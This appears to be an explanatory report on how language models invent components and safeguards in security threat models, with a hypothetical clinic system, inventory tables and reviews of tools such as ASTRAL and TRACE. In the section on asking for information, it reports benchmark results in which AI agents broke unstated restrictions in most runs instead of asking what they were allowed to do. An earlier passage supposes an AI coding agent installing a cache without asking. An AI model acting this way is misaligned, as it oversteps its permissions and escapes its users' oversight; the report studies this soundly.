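An official format can also make an error harder to notice. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, recounts a September 2026 CNN report that US forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship after an analyst's chatbot misidentified its cargo. The analyst had used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence.

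Shostack (2026), in *The Pentagon, China, AI and PHANTOM-B*, suggests that people in the analyst's position ask "what here came from AI". The clinic's auditor could ask the same about the login check only if the team had recorded which statements the model wrote.

### When someone acts on the invention

The developer with the Redis ticket might close it by installing a Redis cache and setting a password. An AI coding agent given the same ticket might do the same without asking anyone. Because of the threat model, the clinic would then have a new component to maintain and protect, along with the exposure the threat model described.

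A recent curl report came close to this. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes 45 claimed vulnerabilities that an automated service from Anthropic sent to the project on 5 November. The curl team confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and decided that 3 were not bugs. Stenberg calls the remaining one completely wrong. It had the problem backwards, and its recommended change would have introduced the vulnerability it described, but the maintainers knew the code well enough to refuse the change.

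When a model invents a software package, an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name, as Spracklen and colleagues warned in 2025. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) measures how often models produce such names in Rust, a programming language whose packages are called crates.

The researchers gave six models 2,794 programming tasks and extracted 48,494 references to crates from the answers. They compared each name with a list they compiled from Rust's public registry and other sources, and 22.23% of the references were not on it. The rate ranged from 16.18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.90% for Claude 4 Opus.

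These figures probably overstate the danger. About 45% of the unlisted names belonged to real parts of Rust's libraries that the models had treated as separate crates. The rest make up roughly 12% of all references, and some of those may be measurement errors. Five of the ten most common unlisted names are ordinary Rust types with a stray "t" in front, such as "tu32" and "thashset", which looks more like a fault in extracting the names than an invention. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their software may have misread some names and that their list lacks some valid alternatives. They also note that naming a crate in Rust code doesn't download anything until a developer adds the crate to a separate project file.

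The invented names are still easy to mistake for real ones. Excluding the misplaced library parts, 86.48% of occurrences were within five single-character changes of an existing crate's name. About a quarter of these names came from more than one model, which would help an attacker guess what to register.

The comparison is limited because no attacker can register a cache inside the clinic's network. But in both cases, the harm depends on someone treating a plausible name as an instruction to install something.

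### When an invented part costs little

The 15 minutes in the illustration may be too high. The clinic's system has only nine elements, so someone who runs it knows that it has no Redis cache and can cross the threat out in seconds. At 30 seconds each, dismissing the 20 ungrounded threats would take 10 minutes.

A wrong threat can also lead to a useful question. A reviewer who reads about logged-in patients' session identifiers in the Redis threat might ask where the web server keeps them, notice that the description has nothing about logging in, and discover the missing login check. By asking, the reviewer might also find a cache that the clinic has but nobody recorded.

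The curl scan gives this argument some support. The team agreed that only 5 of the 45 findings were vulnerabilities, but another 36 were ordinary bugs, so 41 pointed to something worth fixing. However, most of the scan's errors were about how serious a real fault was, whereas a report about a function that doesn't exist leaves the maintainers with nothing to fix.

The objection holds when the reviewer knows the system, the list is short, and the review happens before anyone opens a ticket. It also helps if the invention is a named component that the reviewer can look for. A small team checking its own design may meet all of these conditions, in which case a few invented targets are a minor nuisance.

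It is weaker for larger systems and for outside reviewers. The market-reporting system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues analysed has 46 elements, and a consultant new to it can't tell from memory that a cache in the threat model doesn't exist. Even curl's maintainers, who know their code better than anyone, could not keep up when false reports arrived in large numbers.

The objection is weakest for safeguards. Most websites that hold personal records require a login, so even someone who works at the clinic may read "the login check on P1" and assume that it exists. The phrase requires no action, and since it appears to confirm that the check exists, it doesn't prompt readers to verify it.

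## Writing the system down before generating threats

The clinic's staff can catch a login check that the AI made up only if they have a record of the safeguards that exist, such as an inventory. An inventory is a closed list of the system's configuration, which means that nothing counts as an element of the system until someone adds a row for it.

### The fields of an inventory

Each row describes one element in seven fields:

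- an identifier, such as P1, that stays the same if the element's name changes
- a type, which is external party, process, data store or data flow
- accepted names, which are the terms a threat model may use for the element
- connections, which are the flows that touch a component or the two ends of a flow
- a boundary, which shows where a component sits or which trust boundary a flow crosses
- safeguards, such as a login check
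- a source, which is the place where someone can confirm the row.

Suppose that the clinic has a short design note and a deployment file, which lists the programs for its hosting service to run. Its full inventory might look like this:

| ID | Type | Accepted names | Connections | Boundary | Safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | External party | Patient's browser, web client | F1 | Internet | Not stated | Design note, line 2 |
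| P1 | Process | Web server, clinic website | F1, F2 | Clinic | Not stated | Deployment file, line 3 |
| P2 | Process | Appointment API, booking API | F2, F3, F4 | Clinic | Not stated | Deployment file, line 9 |
| D1 | Data store | Appointments database, bookings database | F3 | Clinic | Not stated | Deployment file, line 16 |
| E2 | External party | Email provider, mail provider | F4 | Email company | Not stated | Design note, line 5 |
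| F1 | Data flow | Page request | E1 to P1 | Crosses from internet to clinic | Not stated | Design note, line 2 |
| F2 | Data flow | API request | P1 to P2 | Inside clinic | Not stated | Deployment file, line 6 |
| F3 | Data flow | Database query | P2 to D1 | Inside clinic | Not stated | Deployment file, line 12 |
| F4 | Data flow | Appointment email | P2 to E2 | Crosses from clinic to email company | Not stated | Design note, line 5 |

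Accepted names prevent false alarms by letting a check match "booking API" in a threat to P2 instead of reporting it as an invented component. Each name must belong to only one row, so the list leaves out "the server", which could mean P1, P2 or the machine that holds D1.

Every safeguard entry reads "not stated", which is different from "none". A safeguard needs its own source before it goes in this field. For example, line 3 of the deployment file shows that the web server exists, but it doesn't show that the server checks logins.

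A language model can help collect names and sources from documents. *Who's Who?* (Fuchss, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that links passages in architecture documents to the components they discuss. A model extracts each component's main name, its alternative names and the full lines that mention it. The team had first asked for line numbers, but the models handled them unreliably. Ordinary code then searches the document for the extracted lines and picks the most similar line if it finds no exact match. An inventory should use stricter matching, because a loose match could attach a real line to an invented component.

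### Choosing sources

No single source covers every field.

| Source | Reliable for | Misses | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment files and code | Programs and settings that the team has written down | Changes made by hand, and the inner workings of outside services | Someone changes the running system but not the file |
| Asset databases (registers of an organisation's machines and software) | What the organisation owns and who is responsible for it | Most data flows, and anything nobody registered | Staff add or retire machines without updating the register |
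| Written documents | Purpose, users and intended design | Parts that nobody wrote about | Plans change but the text stays |
| Diagrams held as data | The exact elements and connections that the author drew | Whatever the author left out | The system changes after the author finishes |
| Diagrams held as images | The same content, if the reader interprets it correctly | The same omissions, plus lines or labels that are hard to read | As above, and the image is harder to edit |
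| Interviews | Everyday operation and undocumented parts | Details that people forget or never knew | Memories fade and staff leave |

Code closely reflects the running system, and tools such as *ThreatForest* start from it, but it doesn't come with a list of components. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Enhanced Automatic Refinement of Architecture Recovery Results Using LLMs*, note that an expert may need hundreds of hours to work out the architecture of a large system. Automatic tools are faster but often inaccurate. One sorted the 2,305 files of the program ArchStudio 4 into 241 groups. The largest group contained 246 files and 80 groups contained only one file each, so the groups would make poor inventory rows.

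Code analysis can also miss data flows. *Query2Diagram* (Baryshnikov, Alekseev and Nikolenko, 2026) points out that tools that read code without running it struggle to show how a program behaves in use. Tools that observe a running program need to capture enough of its behaviour, and might never detect F4 if nobody books an appointment during the observation.

Written documents describe what people intended, which may not be what they built. In *Recovering Software Architecture Intent from Historical Work Items using Generative AI*, Storck, Eisenreich and Wagner (2026) studied this using work items, the records in which software teams plan features and tasks. They had GPT-5.1 draw architecture diagrams from the work items of two projects at a European technology company, then showed the diagrams to three people who knew the projects.

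The three found the diagrams accurate overall but noticed some discrepancies. The diagrams included a login gateway, a cloud storage service and an email service that the work items explicitly described but nobody had built. Another cloud storage service was running but missing from its diagram because no work item mentioned it.

The work items showed that the team had planned the unbuilt storage service, which had looked during the interviews like a best practice that the model had added. Without a link from each component to its source, the researchers could not have told an abandoned plan from something the model invented.

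Interviews can correct old documents, but Storck and colleagues warn that experts can misremember too. If a current deployment file and a design note differ, the file is usually better evidence of what is running. The team should still ask about the difference, since someone may have deployed the wrong thing.

Earlier threat models are a poor source for the system description because they may contain invented details. Jedrzejewski and colleagues propose using them to draft new threat models, but a team should confirm anything it takes from one in another source.

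### Parsers for files, models for prose and images

A parser is a program that reads a file by the fixed rules of its format. It returns the same list from the same file every time, and it can't add a cache just because similar systems usually have one. The list can still be misleading if, for example, the clinic's deployment file defines a test database that nobody ever starts, because the parser would include it. But the row would point to a real line in the file, so the administrator could find the mistake.

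Parsers also work well for diagrams stored as data. *xDECAF* (2026) describes a tool that lets people edit data flow diagrams in a browser and stores them in a format that analysis software can read. *Structured Extraction from Business Process Diagrams Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests how well models read pictures of diagrams, using an answer key produced by parsing the original files. A team that has the original file should parse it instead of asking a model to interpret a picture.

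It is reasonable to use a model to read prose and diagrams, because prose has no fixed format and many diagrams exist only as images. *ASTRIDE* (2025), for example, describes a threat-modelling platform that reads architecture diagrams with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text.

Such models find components much more reliably than connections. *Knossos and Ariadne* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could list every item and connection in 1,200 computer-generated diagrams of six kinds, including networks, circuits and food webs. It also used real diagrams from a human-checked collection introduced in *TopoAgent* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a model misses items or adds wrong ones.

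| Model | Components, generated diagrams | Connections, generated diagrams | Connections, real network-style diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 96.8 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.4 | 70.4 | 51.8 |

Accuracy also depends on how complex the diagram is. GPT-5.6 scored 94.4 for connections on simple generated diagrams and 76.8 on difficult ones. A drawing of the clinic would have only four flows, so it would probably count as simple.

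Mistakes about components lead to mistakes about connections. In one experiment on the real diagrams, the same connection-finding model scored 60.9 with a list of components from the researchers' own component-finding model and 78.2 with a perfect list. This suggests that a person should correct the components before a model looks for connections. Splitting the task without that correction may not help, since GPT-5.6's score for connections in the generated diagrams fell from 81.1 to 77.1 when it listed the components first.

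*Benchmarking and Evaluating VLMs for Software Architecture Diagram Understanding* (Ouyang, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,431 questions about 154 software diagrams. The best, a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, answered 70.18% correctly. When a question called for a list, 21% of Gemini's answers contained only correct items but left some out, while 1% were complete but included extras. For the much weaker GPT-4o mini, the figures were 3% and 19%. The extras could include real parts of the diagram that didn't answer the question, as well as invented items.

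Ouyang and colleagues also found that removing the definitions of terms such as "entity" and "relation" from the prompt lowered the accuracy of three of the four Gemini models by about 6 or 7 percentage points. The best model's accuracy barely changed. A prompt for extracting an inventory should therefore define each type of element. Both tests used older models, so current error rates may be lower.

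### How extraction can invent elements

A model that fills in an inventory can add parts of a typical system that the real one lacks, just as it can when it writes threats. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (Rahmanian, Sami and Yu, 2026), a review of 64 studies, lists invented diagram elements among the common limitations.

*Query2Diagram* measured this for code. Baryshnikov and colleagues took files from popular public projects in 12 programming languages. For each diagram, they gave the model one file and one question about it, and asked for the diagram as a structured list of items and connections. Two experts reviewed 48 diagrams per model and marked every item that could not be derived from the code, such as a made-up class or variable.

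| Model | Items in 48 diagrams | Items not derivable from the code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 245 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 325 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 545 | 19 |
| The same Qwen model, trained further on diagrams by Claude | 479 | 10 |
| The same Qwen model, trained further on Claude's diagrams after people corrected them | 469 | 4 |

Even the worst rate is only about 3.5%. However, GPT-4o avoided inventing items partly by including fewer of them. It supplied 181 items that the experts considered necessary, compared with 252 from Qwen before the extra training. The experts judged only the items, so the counts don't include invented connections. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and each worked from a single file.

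The researchers' software also flagged any item whose name did not appear in the code. They classed these flags as minor defects and reported them only as part of a combined total. Some flagged items were general concepts, which the prompt allowed, rather than inventions. Claude, for example, sometimes grouped the details of a database connection under a few broader labels. This can make a diagram easier to read, but an inventory row needs to describe something that staff can find, so any name that appears in no source should be questioned.

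Prose leaves more room for interpretation. Storck and colleagues ran their process ten times on each project, one with 89 work items and the other with 193. They kept the settings identical and reduced randomness almost to zero. Each run produced a diagram of the system and its surroundings, then a second diagram of the parts inside it, for 40 diagrams in all. The researchers counted the components and connections in each diagram and calculated how much the counts varied:

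Coefficient of variation = standard deviation ÷ mean

| Diagram | Project | Components | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and surroundings | A (89 work items) | 6.6% | 16.8% |
| System and surroundings | B (193 work items) | 15.2% | 33.0% |
| Parts inside the system | A (89 work items) | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| Parts inside the system | B (193 work items) | 15.5% | 38.3% |

Connections varied about two to three times as much as components. For Project B, the ten diagrams of the system and its surroundings had between 7 and 18 connections. Some of this variation is only drawing style, since the model sometimes drew a request and its reply as one connection and sometimes as two. The counts also don't show whether two runs found the same components. The researchers saw high overlap when they inspected the diagrams but did not measure it.

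The second diagram varied more than the first in every case. Storck and colleagues attribute this to the model treating the first diagram as fact, so that small differences in it led to larger ones later. The second diagrams also tended to have fewer components, so a difference of one component changes the percentages more.

A threat-modelling tool has the same weakness if it relies on an unchecked inventory. Suppose an abandoned work item at the clinic proposed a Redis session cache. A model reads it and adds a row, D2, with "Redis session cache" as an accepted name. When the Redis threat appears later, a program compares its wording with the inventory, finds D2 and accepts the reference. Because the threat has passed a check, the reviewer has less reason to question it than if there had been no check.

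A missing row causes the opposite problem. If extraction leaves out the email provider, the same program will reject a valid threat about appointment emails.

### Approving an inventory

Each row needs a source before a person approves it. Code can confirm that a quoted line exists, but the person has to judge whether it supports the row. Storck and colleagues asked their model to link every component to its work items and found that some of the items only loosely supported the component. The person should also check whether the line describes something that exists or something that was only planned.

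The next step is to repeat any extraction that used a language model and compare the results row by row, because the total can stay the same while the elements change. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models*, found that the benefit of combining several outputs levelled off after about five to eight. They tested older models and other kinds of diagram, but five to eight runs is a reasonable starting point.

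If a row of the inventory appears in only some runs, a person should decide whether to keep it. Automatically keeping only what most runs contain could remove correct rows. Chen and colleagues tried this method when using GPT-4o to arrange concepts into a hierarchy. The share of its connections that were correct rose from 75.8% to 84.1%, but the share of the true connections that it found fell from 66.6% to 54.5%.

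Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a row is right, because a model can make the same mistake each time. In *Seeing vs. Counting*, Liu (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash read 96 large grids and record which points had a line between them. When the model read the upright image twice, with close-up checks where the readings disagreed, it got 57 grids entirely right. It got 86 right when the second reading used a rotated copy. Architecture diagrams are more complex than grids, but rotating them for a second reading also takes little effort. For prose, a team could change the order of the documents or use a different model, although Liu did not test either.

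Finally, someone who runs the system should sign off the inventory. At the clinic, the administrator might receive these proposals after five runs over the design note and old work items:

| Proposed row | Runs that included it | Source | Administrator's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 5 of 5 | Design note, line 5 | Approve as E2 |
| Flow from appointment API to email provider | 3 of 5 | Design note, line 5 | Approve as F4 |
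| Flow from web server to database | 2 of 5 | None | Reject, since requests go through P2 |
| Redis session cache | 5 of 5 | Old work item | Reject, since nobody built it |

A majority vote would have handled the first three rows correctly but kept the cache. The administrator should also look for missing rows, since a component that every run overlooked won't be in the list of proposals. Comparing the inventory with the hosting bill or a list of running programs may help.

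The sign-off should record the person's name, the date and the version of each source. It should also list the fields the person checked, because someone who confirmed that P1 exists may not have confirmed its safeguards. When a source changes, the team should recheck the rows that cite it and look for new elements.

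## Dealing with what the configuration leaves out

The clinic's inventory has no row for staff. Receptionists presumably need to see and move appointments, but the inventory doesn't show whether they use the patients' website, their own login page or a program inside the clinic. Because the list is closed, the AI must not write threats as if a separate staff login exists, even though the clinic may have one that nobody recorded.

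When the configuration leaves out part of the system, a team can assume that the part doesn't exist, ask someone who knows, infer the part and label it as a proposal, or analyse each possibility separately.

### Assuming absence

The quickest option is to assume that the clinic has no separate staff login and continue the analysis without threats about staff passwords. That is sound if the administrator has compared the inventory with what the clinic runs and found nothing missing. Without that check, the analysis may miss real threats.

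Human analysts often narrow their work in this way. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 written assumptions from 96 threat models of the same document-delivery system. Students wrote 91 of the models and experts wrote five. Of the students' assumptions, 58% excluded threats, as did 74% of the experts', though the experts wrote only 38. One assumption, "Encryption keys are stored safely", removes every threat that starts with a stolen key.

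About 70% of the students' assumptions stated a condition without explaining its effect on the threat model. If such an assumption proves false, a later reader can't easily tell which threats to restore. Some methods require analysts to exclude threats based on assumptions. In eSTRIDE, a variant of STRIDE that *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) describes, analysts skip threats to elements they assume already have security mechanisms.

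Assuming that the clinic lacks a component removes threats from the model, while assuming that it lacks a safeguard adds them. For example, a team that finds a staff login but no information about limits on password attempts could assume that there are none, and so keep the threat of password guessing. Absence is therefore a safer default for safeguards than for components, as long as the threat still begins with "if".

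### Asking someone who knows

The administrator could probably settle the staff login question in a minute. Asking is best when someone can answer and the answer would change the threats. However, a tool can't rely on a language model to ask unprompted.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder, with information removed or blurred. Five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, attempted the tasks through four harnesses, the software that gives a model its context and tools. Averaged over six kinds of gap, the models asked for information or permission in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with three of the harnesses and 26.6% with the fourth.

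The missing information did not always stop the models from completing tasks. When the researchers left out the goal, the models completed only 13.8% of tasks. When they left out restrictions on what the models could do, the models completed 77.5%, about the same as with full instructions, but broke the unstated restrictions in 95.3% of runs. The models could have asked what they were allowed to do, but they rarely did. In the same way, a model can write a complete-looking threat model of the clinic without knowing how staff log in.

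Late questions are a problem too, because a threat-modelling tool could have based many threats on a guess before it asks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) let three older models question the user during office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked something in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through GPT-5.2's work and 50% of the way through Claude's.

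Prompting a model to ask for missing information helps only partly. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025), reasoning models explicitly told to ask did so in only about half of incomplete maths problems, though their questions usually identified what was missing. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), Li, Wu and Meng had less success with prompts. Their models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information, so the researchers trained a model to ask instead of relying on prompts.

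Ordinary code can turn every inventory field marked "not stated" into a question, without relying on a model to find the gap. But code can't detect that a whole row is missing, such as one for staff. A model is more useful there because it can compare the inventory with what clinics usually need.

The questions should be few and answerable. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to favour questions that were relevant to a programming task and that the user could answer. It generated an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5, with about the same success on the tasks. At the clinic, "Do receptionists log in through the patients' website or some other way?" meets both conditions. The administrator should not have to answer "Is staff authentication secure?", because that is what the threat modelling is meant to determine.

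The blog post *threat modeling with llms* describes a tool built around such questions. One model interviews the developer, and another decides when the answers are detailed enough. The tool then lists attackers, entry points, assets and assumptions for the developer to verify. The post reports a test on one sample application with a known threat model. The tool's precision (the share of its threats that were correct) was 0.46, and its recall (the share of the known threats that it found) was 0.86. StrideGPT, an existing tool, had a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 0.43. These results are encouraging, but the new tool also searched for chains of threats across components, so the interview may not explain the whole difference.

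A tool can also get missing details from the user by showing a draft. According to its project page, *stride gpt* now draws a data flow diagram that the user can edit. Once the user confirms it, later prompts use it as the authoritative description of the system. An administrator may notice missing receptionists faster in a clinic diagram than by reading a list of questions, but might also overlook a plausible component that the model added.

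### Inferring an element and labelling it

Suppose line 7 of the clinic's design note reads "Receptionists move appointments when a doctor is ill", and the administrator is away for a week. A model could propose a staff login page as an inferred element, meaning one that appears in no source but that someone proposes from evidence and labels as a proposal.

*TRACE* builds this into a full threat-modelling method, which the security firm Oak Security developed through its work on blockchain systems. A language model may draft the components, roles and other objects in the system model, but each one must link to a source or carry the label "inferred". If analysts can't trace a claim, they remove it, rewrite it as an assumption or record it as an open question.

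A senior reviewer completes and approves the system model before anyone generates threats from it. Each threat then links to an element or a role, and each of the lowest steps in an attack tree links to a fact or an assumption. Analysts consider their confidence in the system model when they rank threats.

The record of an inferred element needs enough detail for someone to check it later. Van Landuyt and Joosen describe a template by Shostack that records the impact if an assumption is wrong, whom to ask and who will follow it up. Adapted to the clinic, it might look like this:

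| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed element | Staff login page on the web server (P1) |
| Status | Inferred |
| Evidence | Design note, line 7 |
| Impact if wrong | Remove threats to the page and find out how receptionists move appointments |
| Whom to ask | Clinic administrator |
| Who follows up | Threat model reviewer |

Line 7 shows that receptionists can change appointments, but not that they do so through the proposed "staff login page". They might use the patients' website or telephone someone else. A reviewer can notice this gap only if they see the line alongside the proposal.

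An element labeled as inferred also has to keep that label in any attack tree that uses it. If an attacker needs both the inferred staff page and a stolen password, the AND node depends on a page that may not exist. Under an OR node, a route through the page shouldn't make the attacker's goal count as possible until someone confirms that the page exists.

The evidence for *TRACE* comes from professional practice, not a controlled study, so nobody has measured how many invented elements its rules remove. *TRACE* also acknowledges that reviewers may still trust AI output too readily. Inferring a missing element and labelling it as inferred is suitable when evidence points to that particular element and the work can't wait for an answer.

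### Analysing each possibility

The clinic's team could instead write threats for each way that staff might log in.

| Possibility | A threat that follows |
|---|---|
| Staff have their own login page on P1 | An attacker guesses a receptionist's password from the internet. |
| Staff use the patients' login page but have wider rights | A patient gains staff rights through a fault in how P2 assigns them. |
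| Staff use a program inside the clinic | A visitor changes appointments on an unattended computer. |

Some threats apply in every case. Under all three arrangements, a receptionist could deny having moved an appointment, so the team can plan to record staff changes before it learns which arrangement is true. It needs to know that only for the threats that differ between arrangements.

However, the work grows quickly, because n independent yes-or-no gaps produce 2ⁿ possible versions of the system. Five gaps produce 32 versions, and ten produce 1,024. This approach suits one or two important gaps, especially when the designers haven't decided yet or when different customers will install the product differently.

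A lighter version considers only what happens if an assumption fails. The web standards body W3C writes specifications that many companies implement in their own ways, so it can't know every detail of the resulting systems. Its draft *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) recommends asking, for each assumption, what threat would appear if someone violated it.

The table compares the four treatments.

| Treatment | Result for the staff login | Best suited to | Main danger |
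|---|---|---|---|
| Assume absence | No threats about it | A list of components that someone has checked | Real threats disappear |
| Ask | A question to the administrator | Gaps that someone can settle | Nobody asks, or people ignore a long list |
| Infer and label | A proposed element, with its evidence | Strong evidence but no immediate answer | The label gets lost |
| Analyse each possibility | Separate threats for each arrangement | One or two important gaps, or several planned versions | Too many versions |

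### How ASTRAL rebuilds an architecture

Sometimes nobody can answer the questions. Power plants and heating networks can run for decades, with equipment from several suppliers and documents that no longer match the equipment. *From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2026) presents ASTRAL, a tool for such cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment. ASTRAL uses a language model to rebuild the architecture from incomplete diagrams, then to identify threats and attack paths. A probability model turns the result into a risk score.

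Their main example is a Ukrainian heating system disrupted by malware called FrostyGoop, which cut heat to more than 600 apartment buildings for two days. Public reports describe the system only roughly, leaving out details such as firewall rules and the exact position of the remote-access gateways. The researchers drew a partial data flow diagram from these reports and gave it to ASTRAL.

They describe two ways of filling gaps. Pattern completion compares the partial system with a reference architecture, a standard layout for systems of its kind, and infers missing components from the match. One such layout is the Purdue model, which arranges an industrial site in levels from field devices up to office systems. Constrained inference then limits the additions to arrangements that industrial standards allow. For example, field devices may communicate only through industrial protocols, not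 HTTP, the protocol websites use.

These rules can keep out absurd additions, but a real site may not match the standard layout. A plant might have a field device with a web page that someone forgot to turn off, and a reconstruction that follows the rules would leave out this serious weakness. At the clinic, a tool would make the same mistake by assuming that staff log in through a well-protected separate page because good designs have one.

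The prompt for rebuilding the architecture is much stricter than this description of the method. It requires the model to describe only visible content and not "infer or assume details beyond what is visible", but also to list attackers and entry points that are "explicit or implied". These instructions conflict, because listing an implied entry point requires inference.

More usefully, the next prompt, which generates threats, requires the model to fill in a field called "arch_suggestions" with missing information, such as how users prove their identity or how the network is divided. For the clinic, an entry might read "Staff login: not shown". A person can then find the answer and run the analysis again.

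The weakness of this field is that the model lists the gaps in the same response as the threats, so it has already had to write threats without the missing information. The prompt also asks for three or four threats in each of seven categories where they apply, which puts some pressure on the model to fill gaps. A tool could instead ask for the list of gaps while it rebuilds the architecture, then wait for a person to respond, as *TRACE* does with its approval step.

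### What ASTRAL's results show

ASTRAL's results don't fit easily with its ban on inference. For the heating system, Huang, Poskitt and Shar list authentication mechanisms among the information missing from the diagram. They then say ASTRAL "reconstructed" the authentication flows across five trust boundaries. They make similar claims about a medical system and a solar power installation.

If the diagram didn't show these flows, a model that followed the prompt could not have described them. The paper doesn't identify their source. They may have come from other information the researchers supplied, from a later step, or from the model's knowledge of similar systems. The path for the heating system runs from a client through an API and a database to processing and export, which sounds more like a web application than a network of heating controllers.

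The reconstruction also affects the final score. The paper's figures for the heating system fit this calculation:

Risk score = P(successful attack) × P(severe impact) = 0.3404 × 0.6204 ≈ 21.12%

The researchers write that such estimates depend on the rebuilt trust boundaries, relationships and attack paths. An invented path could therefore change the score, and a reader who sees "21.12%" cannot tell which parts of the estimate rest on guesses.

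To find out which features of ASTRAL mattered, the researchers ran an ablation study, removing or changing one feature at a time. They tested five variants on the three systems, with ten runs each, using Mistral Medium 3.1. One variant had no diagrams and another had no prompt rules. Two others changed settings that control randomness. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, while a lower top-p restricts the model to the most likely ones. The table shows the average number of "valid" trust boundaries.

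| Variant | Heating system (FrostyGoop) | Medical system | Solar installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ASTRAL (temperature 0.1, top-p 0.9) | 5.10 | 4.80 | 6.50 |
| Text only, no diagrams | 3.90 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| No prompt rules | 4.00 | 4.30 | 4.70 |
| High temperature (0.9) | 7.50 | 7.90 | 6.70 |
| Low top-p (0.1) | 6.70 | 8.60 | 5.40 |

A boundary counted as valid if it respected the documented protocols and the separation between parts of the system. The researchers had no list of correct boundaries to compare against. The average count for the heating system rose from 5.10 to 7.50 when the model ran at high temperature, but this doesn't show whether the model discovered real boundaries, invented plausible ones or split the same boundaries more finely.

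Even with the full version, the number of boundaries varied between runs on the same diagram, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of the average for each system. Some runs must have missed real boundaries or added false ones, unless the model was only drawing the same boundaries in more or less detail.

Randomness doesn't explain the pattern in how many boundaries the model found, although Huang, Poskitt and Shar suggest that it helped the model find more. The largest increase, from 4.80 to 8.60 on the medical system, came from lowering top-p, which reduces randomness. Lowering top-p also raised the count for the heating system but lowered it for the solar installation.

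The medical diagram was the most abstract of the three and had the largest increases. The researchers attribute this to the model having more freedom to fill in implied parts of the architecture. That is plausible, but a model that invents boundaries would also add more of them when the diagram specifies less.

The study also provides little evidence on whether the prompt rules prevent errors. The researchers counted no impossible attack paths, such as a direct route between two unconnected devices, when the rules were on. They did not report a count with the rules off because those runs didn't produce usable attack models. This suggests that later steps depend on the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules reduce impossible paths.

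According to the text, the average number of trust boundaries for the heating system fell by 11.6% without the prompt rules, but the table's averages, 5.10 and 4.00, give a fall of about 22%. The text and table match for the other two systems.

A separate language model rated the coherence of each architecture description on a scale from 1 to 5. Without the rules, the average score rose slightly on all three systems, from 4.85 to 4.89, from 4.84 to 4.89 and from 4.73 to 4.81. Coherence is therefore a poor test of whether the rules keep a description faithful, since a well-organised description can include boundaries that don't exist.

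Fourteen security practitioners, all from the first author's professional network, also tried ASTRAL and rated it 4.64 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.00 for trustworthiness and reliability. Several wanted to override the tool's assumptions or have it ask for more context. The researchers acknowledge that the evaluation measured practitioners' opinions of the tool, not how accurately it rebuilt the systems.

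A better test would remove some components from a fully documented system and compare ASTRAL's reconstruction with the original. The attack-graph experiment in *Structured but Fragile* made a similar comparison, but it withheld background such as the scenario's name and description rather than components, and models judged the results. The average score for overall faithfulness was 7.57 out of 10 with the most background and 6.03 with the least. Until someone tests ASTRAL's reconstructions against known originals, they are best treated as proposals to check.

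### Whether models should speculate

A good argument for letting models speculate is that documents omit real components that attackers can exploit. For example, Storck and colleagues' diagram left out a storage service that was running. More than a third of the assumptions that Van Landuyt and Joosen studied added architectural information missing from the diagram. One was that employees could reach the data stores from outside the system, which is very close to the clinic's question about staff.

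A model's knowledge of similar systems can help find such omissions. Someone who reads only the clinic's nine rows might never think of receptionists, but a model trained on descriptions of many booking systems would probably include them. A strict ban on speculation would lose that benefit. W3C's guide also encourages some speculation by suggesting that reviewers ask whether a diagram is missing an element or a boundary.

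But the analysis can include the guess as a question. "Do receptionists have a separate login?" points the team to the same possible weakness as "An attacker guesses a receptionist's password on the staff login page". If the answer is no, the team crosses out the question instead of tracing a false threat through tickets, tests and audit records. If the answer is yes, the administrator adds a row with a source, and the model can write threats about it.

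This works less well for an old heating plant whose builders have gone. An engineer may still be able to inspect the equipment or look at network traffic. If that is impossible, the team can keep the guess as an inferred element, or write the threat as a condition: "If the plant allows remote access, an attacker could use it to change the heating controls". People will need to find these assumptions again when new information appears. According to the *Threat Modeling Project* from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, a threat model usually includes a list of assumptions that people can check or challenge later.

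Under this approach, extra suggestions do much less harm. At high temperature, ASTRAL listed an average of 2.4 more trust boundaries for the heating system than at the normal setting. These could distort the risk score if they were recorded as facts, but as questions they would give an engineer two or three more things to check.

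## Adding security knowledge without adding components

The clinic's inventory lists the parts of its system but doesn't explain how attackers steal login sessions or forge emails. A language model has learned some of this in training, and many threat-modelling tools supply more through retrieval, which means searching a collection of documents and placing the matching passages in the model's prompt. Those passages can mention parts that the clinic's system doesn't have.

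### System facts and general knowledge

Retrieval can supply facts about the system under review, such as line 5 of the clinic's design note, which covers appointment emails. It can also supply general security knowledge, such as catalogues of attack methods, records of known vulnerabilities and threat models of other systems.

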